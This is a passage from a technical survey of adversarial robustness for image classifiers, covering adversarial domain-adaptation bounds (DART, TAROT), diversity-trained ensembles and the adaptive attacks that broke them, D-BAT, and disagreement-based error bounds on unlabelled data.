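The formula compares $F$'s output on the clean image with $G$'s output on the perturbed one. It therefore doesn't measure disagreement on the same input, although Arani and colleagues describe the perturbations as marking the regions where the two models differ most. If the natural model is certain of the true label, the KL divergence equals $-\ln G_y(x+\delta)$ and the search is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, so the natural model affects the attack only when it is unsure or wrong.

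The second network may help mainly by providing soft labels, which also seemed to help in Model Alignment. On CIFAR-10, the average entropy of the outputs, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes, was 0.42 with ordinary adversarial training and 1.80 with concurrent training. TRADES, which has no second network, reached 1.68.

Arani and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the weight on agreement between the two networks. As they raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, the robust model's accuracy under attack rose from 48.9% to 55.1%, while its clean accuracy fell by only a point. At $\alpha = 1$, the losses no longer include the labels, so the networks train only to match each other. Both then classified 10% of clean images correctly, which is chance for ten classes, and none under attack.

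With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, concurrent training was still slightly ahead under PGD with 1,000 steps, with 53.6% accuracy compared with 52.1% for TRADES and 47.5% for adversarial training. With the larger WRN-28-10, it led TRADES by 1.4 points at 20 steps but was 0.2 points behind at 1,000. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2, it reached 44.3% accuracy under attack and 68.2% clean accuracy, compared with 42.4% and 65.7% for adversarial training. Arani and colleagues attacked their models with PGD and transferred perturbations, but not with AutoAttack. Given how much AFD lost under AutoAttack, gains of one or two points under PGD are weak evidence of greater robustness.

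### Disagreement under worst-case perturbations

A developer may face an attack and a change of data at once, for instance when a digit classifier trained on scanned forms has to read house numbers that someone has perturbed. Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer*, extended the HΔH-divergence to this case. They let the attacker choose each perturbation to make two classifiers disagree. If one counts labels, the adversarial disagreement on a distribution $D$ is

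$$\widetilde{\mathrm{dis}}_D(h,h') = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[h(x+\delta) \ne h'(x+\delta) \text{ for some } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\right]$$

The adversarial HΔH-divergence is the largest change in this quantity between two distributions. In a bound like Ben-David's, it limits how much robust accuracy can fall on the new data.

Adversarial disagreement can be high even for classifiers that are almost the same. For example, two classifiers with thresholds at 0.50 and 0.51 disagree on 1% of inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move any input between 0.40 and 0.61 into the gap between the thresholds, so the adversarial disagreement is 21%. But the divergence doesn't always increase with the budget. If the attacker can move every input into the gap on both distributions, the adversarial disagreement is 100% on both, so it doesn't change between them.

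The main theorem of Deng and colleagues concerns the sampling part of the bound, which depends on the Rademacher complexity of pairs of classifiers. They studied linear models $w \cdot x$ with $d$ input values, whose weights have a $p$-norm of at most $W$. With $n$ samples, the complexity under attack exceeds the complexity without an attack by at most

$$\frac{cW^2\sqrt{d\ln n}}{\sqrt{n}}\;\epsilon d^{1/p^*}\left(\epsilon d^{1/p^*} + \max_i \|x_i\|_{p^*}\right), \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{p^*}=1$$

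where $c$ is a constant. The budget appears once outside the brackets and once inside, so this term grows in proportion to $\epsilon$ for small budgets and to $\epsilon^2$ for large ones. The usual image budgets are small compared with the pixel values, which makes the growth close to proportional.

The effect of dimension depends on how the weights are limited. If the pixel values stay in a fixed range and one ignores the logarithm, the term grows as follows:

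| Limit on the weights | Growth of the term | Samples needed to keep it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values ($p=1$) | $d^{0.5}$ | proportional to $d$ |
| Euclidean norm ($p=2$) | $d^{1.5}$ | proportional to $d^3$ |
| Largest single weight ($p=\infty$) | $d^{2.5}$ | proportional to $d^5$ |

Going from colour images of 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies $d$ by 49, so the term grows by a factor of 7 with the first limit and 343 with the second. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the weights small. Both limits are upper limits, so the true complexity may grow more slowly.

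They also prove a lower bound and conclude from it that the complexity under attack is always larger than the complexity without one. For $p$ up to 2, the theorem shows only that it is at least as large. For $p$ above 2, the lower bound falls below the complexity without an attack, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A larger term in an upper bound also doesn't prove that robustness is harder to transfer than ordinary accuracy.

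Their experiments with five sets of digits show that it often is, but not always. For adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack fell more than clean accuracy in 13 of the 20 transfers. In the transfer from computer-generated digits to house numbers, clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.1% and accuracy under attack from 84.8% to 17.9%. From house numbers to handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by 20 points but accuracy under attack rose by 4.

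### The DART bound

Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, bound the error under attack on a shifted distribution without requiring any perturbed source data. Let $\tilde T$ be any version of the shifted data that the attacker can produce within the budget. Leaving out the sampling term, and with the HΔH-divergence as defined earlier, their bound is

$$\mathrm{err}^{adv}_T(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \sup_{\tilde T}\left[2\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,\tilde T) + 2\lambda(S,\tilde T)\right]$$

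The worst perturbations for $h$ produce one particular distribution $\tilde T$, and Ben-David's bound holds for any distribution, including this one. The developer doesn't know in advance which $\tilde T$ this is, so the bound uses the worst one. This argument alone gives the result without the factors of two.

The usual assumption that the joint error $\lambda$ is small is harder to justify for worst-case perturbations, so Wang and colleagues tried to control this error during training. They replaced it with the errors of the classifier being trained, which are easier to compute. The right side of the bound then contains twice the classifier's error on the worst perturbed data. If the classifier errs on 40% of that data, the right side is at least 80%, whatever the divergence. The inequality is still true, but it no longer explains why reducing the divergence should help, so the evidence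 for that has to come from experiments.

DART trains a network to label the source data, while an attacker perturbs the unlabelled shifted images to raise two losses, the divergence (usually estimated with a discriminator) and the classification error. Because the true labels are missing, DART uses another model's predictions as pseudo-labels. It replaces that model with the current network whenever accuracy on a small labelled validation set improves. A developer without any labels for the new data would need a different way to decide when to replace the model.

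Wang and colleagues tested DART on 46 combinations of source and shifted data, with a budget of 2. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack for the version with clean source data:

| Datasets | Adversarial training on source | TRADES with pseudo-labels | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 61.7% | 69.4% | 74.4% |
| OfficeHome | 29.9% | 40.6% | 39.6% |
| PACS | 47.0% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| VisDA | 28.5% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

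OfficeHome, PACS and VisDA contain pictures of objects in different styles, such as photographs and drawings. Most of the improvement over source-only training comes from perturbing the shifted images and training on pseudo-labels. TRADES can do this without estimating a divergence. DART adds five points on digits and about two on PACS and VisDA, but loses one on OfficeHome. Another version of DART, which uses perturbed source images, reached 41.6% on OfficeHome.

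In an ablation on three of the combinations, removing the divergence lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.4, 21.7 and 3.4 points. Removing the pseudo-label loss instead lowered it by 17.0, 13.2 and 18.9 points. Matching the features therefore helps, but in two of the three cases it helped much less than training on perturbed images with pseudo-labels, even though some of those labels were wrong.

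### A critic instead of a discriminator

In 2025, Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, returned to disagreement between classifiers. They fix the classifier $f$, as in the disparity discrepancy, and train a critic $f'$ on the same features. The critic sees each shifted image before the attack and $f$ sees it afterwards:

$$\sup_{f'}\left(\Pr_{x \sim T}\left[f'(x) \ne f(x+\delta) \text{ for some } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\right] - \mathrm{dis}_S(f',f)\right)$$

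This is a simplified version, since Yang and colleagues use a margin loss instead of counting labels. If $f$ mislabels a perturbed image, either the best joint classifier mislabels the original image or it labels the original differently from how $f$ labels the perturbed one. The joint error in their bound therefore involves only unperturbed images, which is a weaker requirement than DART's, but the discrepancy has to account for all the damage from the attack.

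TAROT also trains on perturbed images with pseudo-labels, and it starts from a network that has already had adversarial training. Yang and colleagues gave the competing methods the same start. The strongest competitor was plain adversarial training on pseudo-labels, without any critic. These are the results under AutoAttack on the shifted data:

| Dataset | Budget | Pseudo-labels only | TAROT |
|---|---|---|---|
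| Office-31 | 16 | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| OfficeHome | 16 | 44.4% | 46.8% |
| VisDA | 8 | 37.8% | 37.8% |

On DomainNet, a harder collection, TAROT gained 2.3 to 3.2 points on average, depending on the source. The comparison did not include DART.

TAROT's advantage is much larger on the source data, but much of this gap is to be expected because TAROT trains on the labelled source images and its competitor doesn't. After adaptation from artistic images to photographs in OfficeHome, with a budget of 8, TAROT labelled 64.2% of artistic images correctly under attack, compared with 19.4% for training on pseudo-labels only. Styles that neither method had trained on give a fairer test of whether the features are robust in general. In six such tests, TAROT scored between 1.0 point lower and 3.8 points higher than its competitor.

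AutoAttack wasn't designed specifically against TAROT or DART, but the finished model in both is an ordinary network without the critic or discriminator, so an attacker has no extra component to fool. Their small gains over pseudo-labels are therefore more credible than AFD's large lead under PGD, although a stronger attack could still reduce them.

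## Ensembles whose members are trained to disagree

The defences in the last section train features so that classifiers agree on them. A defender can also use disagreement after a model is deployed. An ensemble runs several classifiers, called its members, on the same input and combines their outputs, usually by averaging their probabilities or by majority vote. If no perturbation within the budget misleads all the members in the same way, those that still give the true label may outvote the others. Even if they don't, the defender can use the disagreement to flag the input as a possible attack.

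Bagnall and colleagues built an ensemble to detect adversarial inputs. Its members learn to label clean inputs correctly and to disagree on copies with random noise. Each member ranks the labels from most to least likely, and the ensemble adds up the ranks of each label. The smallest total measures disagreement. With three members and three classes, the total for "cat" is 3 if every member ranks it first. If each member has a different favourite and the other ranks are spread evenly, all three totals are 6. The ensemble rejects an input when its smallest total exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs.

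### A vote among three members

Suppose three members label nine perturbed pictures as cat or dog, and each gets three wrong. The majority vote's accuracy depends on how these errors overlap.

| Errors | Average disagreement between two members | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three err on the same three pictures | 0% | 33% |
| Two err together on four pictures, one errs alone on another | 37% | 44% |
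| Two err together on three pictures, one errs alone on three others | 44% | 33% |
| Each errs alone on three pictures | 67% | 0% |

In the second row, the members often disagree, but the vote is worse than any single member. With two labels, exactly two of the three pairs disagree whenever the members split. Pairwise disagreement is therefore the same whether one member is wrong and the vote is right, or two members are wrong and the vote is wrong too.

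Disagreement can't make up for weak members either. If an attack fools each of three members on a share $q$ of the pictures, the majority vote fails on at least $(3q-1)/2$ of them, because at most one member can be wrong when the vote is right. At $q = 80\%$, the vote fails on at least 70% of the pictures, however the errors are distributed.

The errors in the table are fixed, but an attacker can choose perturbations that make errors coincide. Suppose members A, B and C each err if the value of one particular pixel rises by 8, and that pixel is different for each member. A perturbation made on A alone changes one pixel and doesn't transfer to B or C. An attacker who knows all three members can raise two of the pixels by 8 and make the majority vote wrong. The maximum norm limits each pixel separately, so it stays at 8 when the second pixel changes. Under a limit on the Euclidean norm, the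 attacker would need $8\sqrt{2}$, or about 11.3, which is only 41% more.

Low transfer between members is weak evidence that an ensemble resists an attack on all of them. The vote is safe only if no single perturbation within the budget can fool two members at once, for example because one errs only when a pixel gets brighter and another only when it gets darker.

### Different predictions on the wrong classes

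Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP), which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed, makes the members differ in the probabilities they give to wrong classes. Requiring them to give different predicted labels would cost accuracy, but they can all favour the true label and still differ in their second choices. For an image with label $y$, the training loss is

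$$\sum_k -\ln p_{k,y} \;-\; \alpha H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta \ln \det(M^\top M)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the members' outputs and $H$ is its entropy. Each column of $M$ contains one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 if the columns are all at right angles to each other and 0 if two are the same.

With three members and ten classes, the best solution divides the nine wrong classes among the members. For a picture of a dog, every member might give "dog" a probability of 0.7. One member gives 0.1 each to car, frog and ship, another gives 0.1 each to plane, truck and cat, and the third gives 0.1 each to the remaining three classes. Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, the best solution is for every member to be certain of the true label, which leaves no probability to divide among the wrong classes.

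They tested ensembles of three small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD, at a budget of about 2.6 on the scale from 0 to 255. The ADP ensemble labelled 48.4% of the perturbed images correctly, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble, and it was slightly more accurate on clean images. They also used the determinant to detect larger perturbations, but tested this with standard attacks, which don't try to evade detection.

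ADP controls the members' outputs on clean training images. These outputs reveal little about the direction or distance an attacker must move an image to make the members err.

### Different input gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, diversify these directions instead. The gradient of a member's loss with respect to the image gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Their Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL) penalises members whose gradients point the same way:

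$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i + \lambda \ln \sum_{a<b} \exp\left(\cos(\nabla_x \ell_a, \nabla_x \ell_b)\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy of member $i$, and the second term is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two gradients. With two members, the cosine can fall to −1, in which case a small step that raises one loss lowers the other. Larger ensembles can't reach −1 for every pair. The sum of $N$ unit vectors can't have a negative squared length, so the largest cosine is at least $-1/(N-1)$, or −0.25 for five members.

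Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only against transfer attacks. They made the perturbations on a separately trained ensemble with the same architecture, using a budget of about 8. Under the strongest attack, five ResNet-20 networks trained with GAL labelled 50.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10.2% for an ordinary ensemble. Clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.0% with GAL.

### Different vulnerable features

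A gradient describes a network only in the immediate neighbourhood of an image. DVERGE, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, looks further away, for the features that a perturbation would exploit. It takes a source image $x_s$ with label $y_s$ and another image $x$, and searches near the source image for one that member $i$ represents in the same way as $x$:

$$x'_i = \arg\min_{z}\ \|f_i^l(z) - f_i^l(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

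where $f_i^l$ is the output of layer $l$. If $x_s$ shows a cat and $x$ shows a dog, the result still looks like the cat, but member $i$ is likely to label it "dog". The other members then train to label it "cat". Every member takes its turn to supply such images, and the layer changes at random from epoch to epoch.

This resembles adversarial training, except that each member learns only from perturbations made on the others. It can therefore keep fragile features that the others don't share. Yang and colleagues wanted to preserve these features because they help accuracy on clean images. Training isn't much faster, though, at 10.5 hours for three members compared with 11.5 hours for adversarial training.

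In three-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, DVERGE greatly reduced transfer between members. At a perturbation budget of about 8, only 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one member also fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% for ADP and above 80% between two of the members for GAL. Yang and colleagues also attacked the complete ensembles. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the ensemble and computes the perturbation against all the members together.

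| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack | Transfer attack from ensembles with the same defence | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | not tested | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | not tested | 48.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | not tested | 44.1% |

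The DVERGE row matches the example with three pixels. Hardly any perturbation made on one member fools another, but an attack on all three succeeds on almost every image. Yang and colleagues designed DVERGE to defend against transfer attacks, and it does help. But its accuracy fell by more than half when the attacker used DVERGE ensembles as substitutes instead of ordinary ensembles. Separately trained DVERGE ensembles must therefore share some weaknesses.

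More members help a little, but even with eight, accuracy under the white-box attack was only 10.7%, far below that of adversarial training. Combining disagreement training with adversarial training raised clean accuracy by four points but lowered white-box accuracy by the same amount. At a budget of 2.6, the combination beat adversarial training under the white-box attack too, by 71.4% to 69.1%.

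### Different gradients and smooth members

*TRS* (2021) explains why different gradients aren't enough. Two classifiers can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries very close together, if the boundaries are jagged. Its method, the Transferability Reduced Smooth ensemble, adds a penalty for every pair of members:

$$\lambda_a \left|\cos(\nabla_x \ell_1, \nabla_x \ell_2)\right| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le \delta} \left(\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_1\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_2\|_2\right)$$

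The first part is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. GAL instead favours opposite gradients, which *TRS* rejects because the two members would then contradict each other. The second part searches near each image for the point where the losses are steepest and flattens them there.

An upper bound in the paper shows how much each part can contribute. For two members and a targeted attack with a Euclidean norm of at most $\epsilon$, the share of images on which both output the target class is at most

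$$\frac{\xi_1 + \xi_2}{\ell_{min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1+S)/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the average losses on clean data, $\ell_{min}$ is the smallest loss that either member has on the target class for a clean image, $B$ is the largest gradient norm, $S$ is the largest cosine between the gradients, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradients change. The proof holds for any perturbation within the budget, including one made on both members at once.

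Suppose the average losses are 0.1, $\ell_{min}$ is 5, $\epsilon B$ is 1 and $\beta$ is negligible. The bound is 6.7% if the gradients are identical. It falls only to 6.1% if they are at right angles, because the factor in brackets falls from 2 to 1.71. Halving $B$ while the gradients stay identical lowers the bound to 5%, so flattening the losses can reduce it more than making the gradients point in different directions.

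The experimental results, which are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks, are consistent with this. FGSM takes one large step along the sign of the gradient, and PGD takes 50 small ones.

| Ensemble | FGSM, budget 5 | PGD, budget 2.6 | PGD, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradient directions only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
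| Directions, with flatter losses only at the image itself | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Full TRS method | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Without the smoothness term, the ensemble's accuracy under PGD is zero. Its 56.1% accuracy under FGSM shows only that a single gradient step is a poor attack on it. The full method is the most robust of these ensembles under PGD, but its accuracy is only 15.1%. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained ensemble of three kept 59.2% at the same budget. The two sets of tests seem comparable, since DVERGE scored 10.2% in theirs and 10.5% here.

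### Attacks designed for the defence

The ADP results in this table are far below the 48.4% that Pang and colleagues reported at a budget of 2.6. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) had already explained the gap. It re-examined 13 published defences, including ADP, with adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed or tuned for one particular defence.

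Two details in the ADP results made them suspicious. The ensemble appeared to resist some attacks better than an adversarially trained one, and PGD did worse than BIM, a nearly identical attack without PGD's random starting point. Pang and colleagues had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the limit only if it moved the same way every time. Tramèr and colleagues took the trained ensemble that Pang and colleagues had released and improved the attack in stages:

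| Attack at a budget of 2.6 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original PGD with 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary attack added | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The boundary attack begins with a heavily distorted image that the ensemble already mislabels, then follows the decision boundary back towards the original. PGD had stopped too early, and most of the apparent robustness disappeared when it ran for longer. None of these changes exploits anything specific to disagreement.

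Tramèr and colleagues broke two other ensembles. One combined networks trained on different groupings of the classes, and its accuracy at a budget of 8 fell from a reported 57% to below 5%. The other, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. The vote isn't differentiable, so they attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities. The average is an imperfect objective, since two wrong members are enough to win the vote, but 100 steps of PGD still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

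They contacted the researchers behind all 13 defences before publishing. One group didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. Later researchers tested ensembles more carefully. Yang and colleagues repeated their attacks on DVERGE with up to 1,000 steps, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points. The low white-box figures for DVERGE are therefore probably close to its true robustness, although a different kind of attack could still lower them.

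Misleading gradients remain a problem for newer defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested an ensemble that its developers had already evaluated with AutoAttack. It found that they had overestimated the defence's robustness because its gradients were of little use to the attack.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The four methods are still standard reference points, and both *Learning from Peers* (2025) and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) list all of them among earlier ensemble defences. *Two is Better than One* (2025) tried the ADP, GAL and DVERGE losses in its own defence, an ensemble of compact networks. Switching between these losses changed each reported CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than two points. By contrast, in Yang and colleagues' tests with three members and a budget of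 about 8, accuracy under transfer attacks ranged from 0% with ADP to 51% with DVERGE. The robustness of the compact ensembles must therefore come mostly from something other than the choice of diversity loss.

Diversity can matter more under a different rule for combining the members' outputs. *AdROD* (2026) defends the object detectors in self-driving cars against an attack on stop-sign recognition. Its ensemble keeps every object that any member detects, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool all the members instead of a majority. The attack succeeded 19.5% of the time when the members differed in both their weights and their functions, and 49.8% or 61.3% of the time when they differed in only one of these. But by a standard measure, average precision was lower with both kinds of diversity, at 42.4%, than with only one, at 47.6% or 54.4%, probably because the ensemble also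 keeps every member's false detections. These are the developers' own results against one attack.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines a similar question for language models, whose developers often combine several filters against harmful requests. One filter let through 3% of requests from one family of attacks and 19% from another. A second filter stopped one attacker completely and had no effect on another. The measured diversity of a set of filters therefore depends on the attacker, and the paper recommends treating a diversity estimate from a weak attacker as an upper bound. The transfer rates of 3% to 6% between DVERGE's members call for the same caution because they came from an attacker who considered only one member at a time.

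### Disagreement to avoid shortcuts

Ensembles can also disagree for a reason unrelated to attacks. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label in the training data, even if it no longer predicts the label on new data. Suppose all the cats in a training set are indoors and all the dogs are outdoors. A network can label every picture in the set correctly using only the background, which is then called a shortcut. We can't tell from the training data whether the network relies on the animal or the background.

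Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) to find both features. Members learn to agree on the training data and to disagree on unlabelled data from a different distribution. Marchant and colleagues treat this objective as a weighted form of disagreement discrepancy. In terms of error and disagreement rates, a new member $h_2$ minimises

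$$\mathrm{err}_S(h_2) - \alpha\,\mathrm{dis}_T(h_1, h_2)$$

where $h_1$ is a member trained earlier and $\alpha$ is a weight that the developer tunes. With two classes, if the members give "cat" the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, D-BAT's surrogate loss for the disagreement is

$$-\ln\left[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that labels drawn independently from the two members' outputs differ. If $p_1$ is 0.9, the loss is 1.71 when $p_2$ is also 0.9 and 0.20 when $p_2$ is 0.1. If $p_1$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.69 for any $p_2$, so it does not train the new member on such inputs.

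Suppose the first member has learned to classify pictures by their background, and the unlabelled pictures show cats outdoors and dogs indoors. A second member that relies on the animal agrees with the first on all the training pictures and disagrees on all the unlabelled ones, which is what the loss rewards. If the unlabelled pictures contained only the combinations found in the training set, the two aims would conflict, and the second member could disagree only by making errors on pictures like those it was trained on. The method therefore depends on unlabelled data in which the shortcut and the useful feature predict different labels. Disagreement between the members suggests that the prediction is uncertain, but the method doesn't identify which member is right.

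Pagliardini and colleagues reported that D-BAT reduced shortcut learning in several experiments and improved uncertainty estimates, the detection of unfamiliar inputs and transfer to new distributions. These experiments concern natural shifts, where the new inputs differ from the training data for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

An attacker chooses each new input because the classifier gets it wrong. A perturbed picture of a cat indoors still shows a cat indoors, and D-BAT trains its members to agree on pictures like that. Its loss does not move their decision boundaries further from the training images. The second member may recognise the animal from fine patterns in the fur that a change of 8 per pixel can erase. It would then do well on cats outdoors but still fail under attack.

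Zhao and colleagues' tests of M3D support this distinction. At the same budget, the attack usually succeeded on networks trained with stylised or otherwise altered photographs but usually failed on adversarially trained ones.

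## Estimating a classifier's error on unlabelled data with a disagreeing critic

D-BAT uses unlabelled data to train a more varied ensemble, but a developer can also use such data to judge a finished classifier. Suppose a hospital wants to adopt a tumour detector trained on other hospitals' slides but has no labels for its own. Rosenfeld and Garg would keep the detector fixed and train a critic to agree with it on the old slides and disagree with it on the new ones. If one assumption holds, the detector's error rate on the new slides is at most its error rate on the old slides plus the critic's disagreement discrepancy.

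### The bound

Let $h$ be the fixed classifier and $y^*$ the function that gives every input its true label. An error is a disagreement with $y^*$, so by the definition of the disagreement discrepancy

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) = \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \Delta(h, y^*)$$

The last term is unknown because it depends on the missing labels. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic $h'$ achieves at least as large a discrepancy as the true labelling, $\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,h')$. Then

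$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \mathrm{dis}_T(h,h') - \mathrm{dis}_S(h,h')$$

A developer can estimate every term on the right from held-out data, and only the source data need labels. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the sampling error. Each of the $n_S$ source inputs changes the estimate by between $-1/n_S$ and $1/n_S$, and each of the $n_T$ shifted inputs adds either 0 or $1/n_T$. The squared widths of these ranges add up to $4/n_S + 1/n_T$, so the true sum exceeds the estimate by more than $t$ with a probability of at most

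$$\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{4/n_S + 1/n_T}\right)$$

Setting this to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the final bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h) + \widehat{\Delta}(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

The sampling term doesn't depend on the complexity of the hypothesis class, because the developer evaluates a single, already trained critic on held-out data.

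Suppose the hospital has 10,000 labelled old slides and 2,000 unlabelled new ones. The detector errs on 8% of the old slides. The critic disagrees with it on 3% of the old slides and 25% of the new ones, a discrepancy of 22 points. With $\delta = 0.01$, the sampling term is 4.6 points, so the upper bound on the detector's error on the new slides is 8 + 22 + 4.6 = 34.6%. With only 68 new slides, the sampling term would be at least 18.4 points, no matter how many old slides there were. Some of the shifts Rosenfeld and Garg tested had 68 images or fewer.

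### When the assumption fails

The assumption would hold automatically if the class of critics contained the true labelling function and training always found the best critic. The critics are only linear layers, but Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that linear classifiers on a network's features can be accurate even after large shifts. They also argue that the true labels aren't chosen to make the classifier fail, whereas the critic is trained to disagree with it. If the true labelling were the worst possible one, the classifier's accuracy on new data would be 0%.

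As they point out, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the sampling term. The proof therefore can't establish that the bound holds for a new dataset. It is useful because it reduces that question to a condition simple enough for a developer to see in advance where it might fail.

One such case is domain-adversarial training, which makes source and shifted features hard to tell apart. A critic with a large discrepancy could tell them apart, so this training tends to eliminate such critics, whether or not the classifier is accurate. In the earlier example with swapped cat and dog features, every critic that uses these features has a discrepancy of zero. If the classifier makes no errors on the source data, the bound consists of the sampling term alone, even though the classifier misclassifies every shifted animal.

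### Comparison with other estimators

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including satellite images and slides of lymph nodes. They compared it with four estimators based on a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted label:

- Average confidence (AC) takes the mean confidence on the shifted data as the estimated accuracy.
- Difference of confidences (DoC) adds the drop in mean confidence to the source error.
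- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the confidence level below which the share of source inputs equals the source error rate, then counts the shifted inputs below that level.
- Confidence optimal transport (COT) measures how far the predicted probabilities on shifted data are from the labels in the source data.

The table leaves out domain-adversarial training. An estimate is safe if it is no lower than the true error rate.

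| Method | Average distance from true error, in points | Safe estimates | Average shortfall of the others, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 16.7% | 12.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.5 |
| Critic using all features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Critic using only scores | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Critic using only scores, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |

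An unbiased estimator would be too low about half the time. The confidence-based estimators were too low for at least 70% of the shifts, and they were furthest off when the true error was high. The critic's bound almost always held but was much less precise, especially when the critic could use all the features.

As expected, after domain-adversarial training, only 75.0% of the bounds from a critic that used only scores were safe. All the bounds from critics with access to the full features were still safe, but they were 19.2 points from the true error on average.

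The confidence-based methods aim for accuracy, so comparing how often their estimates are safe puts them at a disadvantage. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore also used the other datasets to learn a constant to add to each method's error estimates. When they aimed for 95% safe estimates, COT reached 94.4%, with an average distance of 14.0 points. That is slightly more precise than the critic's 15.0, although Rosenfeld and Garg conclude that the adjusted methods are less precise than their bound. The critic's remaining advantage is that its unsafe estimates were only 0.1 points too low on average, compared with 6.5 for COT, but the critic's figure comes from only about one shift in ninety.

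Once the true labels are available, a developer can check the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg checked it for shifts with at least 500 images, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of a false confirmation. They confirmed it for 55.7% of these shifts with critics that used all the features and for 25.7% with critics that used only scores. The other cases were undecided, because failing to confirm the assumption doesn't show that it is false. They found that the bound failed no more often than $\delta$ allows, but in the replication by Marchant and colleagues it failed too often at the strictest settings.

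The critic's training can also hint, without labels, that a bound is too low. As Rosenfeld and Garg removed more of the features' information, the bounds became lower and eventually unsafe, and the critics took longer to learn to agree with the classifier on source data. They measured this by dividing the highest agreement by the total distance the agreement moved to reach it, counting from zero. If the agreement is 0.90 after one round of training and 0.98 after the next, the score is 1. If it goes from 0.60 to 0.90, down to 0.70 and up to 0.95, the score is 0.70. Low scores tended to go with bounds that were too low, but the correlation was rough, and they describe the score as the first measure they tried.

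### Correcting for overlap

Source and shifted data often overlap. For example, many slides from a new hospital will look like the slides the classifier was trained on, so it should label most of them correctly. If the critic disagrees with the classifier on these slides, the error estimate will include mistakes that the classifier is unlikely to make.

In the earlier example with three groups of inputs, group A makes up 40% of the source data and 50% of the shifted data, so a critic that disagrees with the classifier on all of group A adds 10 points to the discrepancy. Suppose the classifier errs on 4% of group A in both distributions. These errors make up 1.6% of source inputs and 2.0% of shifted inputs, so group A adds only 0.4 points to the real increase in error, and the critic inflates the bound by the other 9.6 points.

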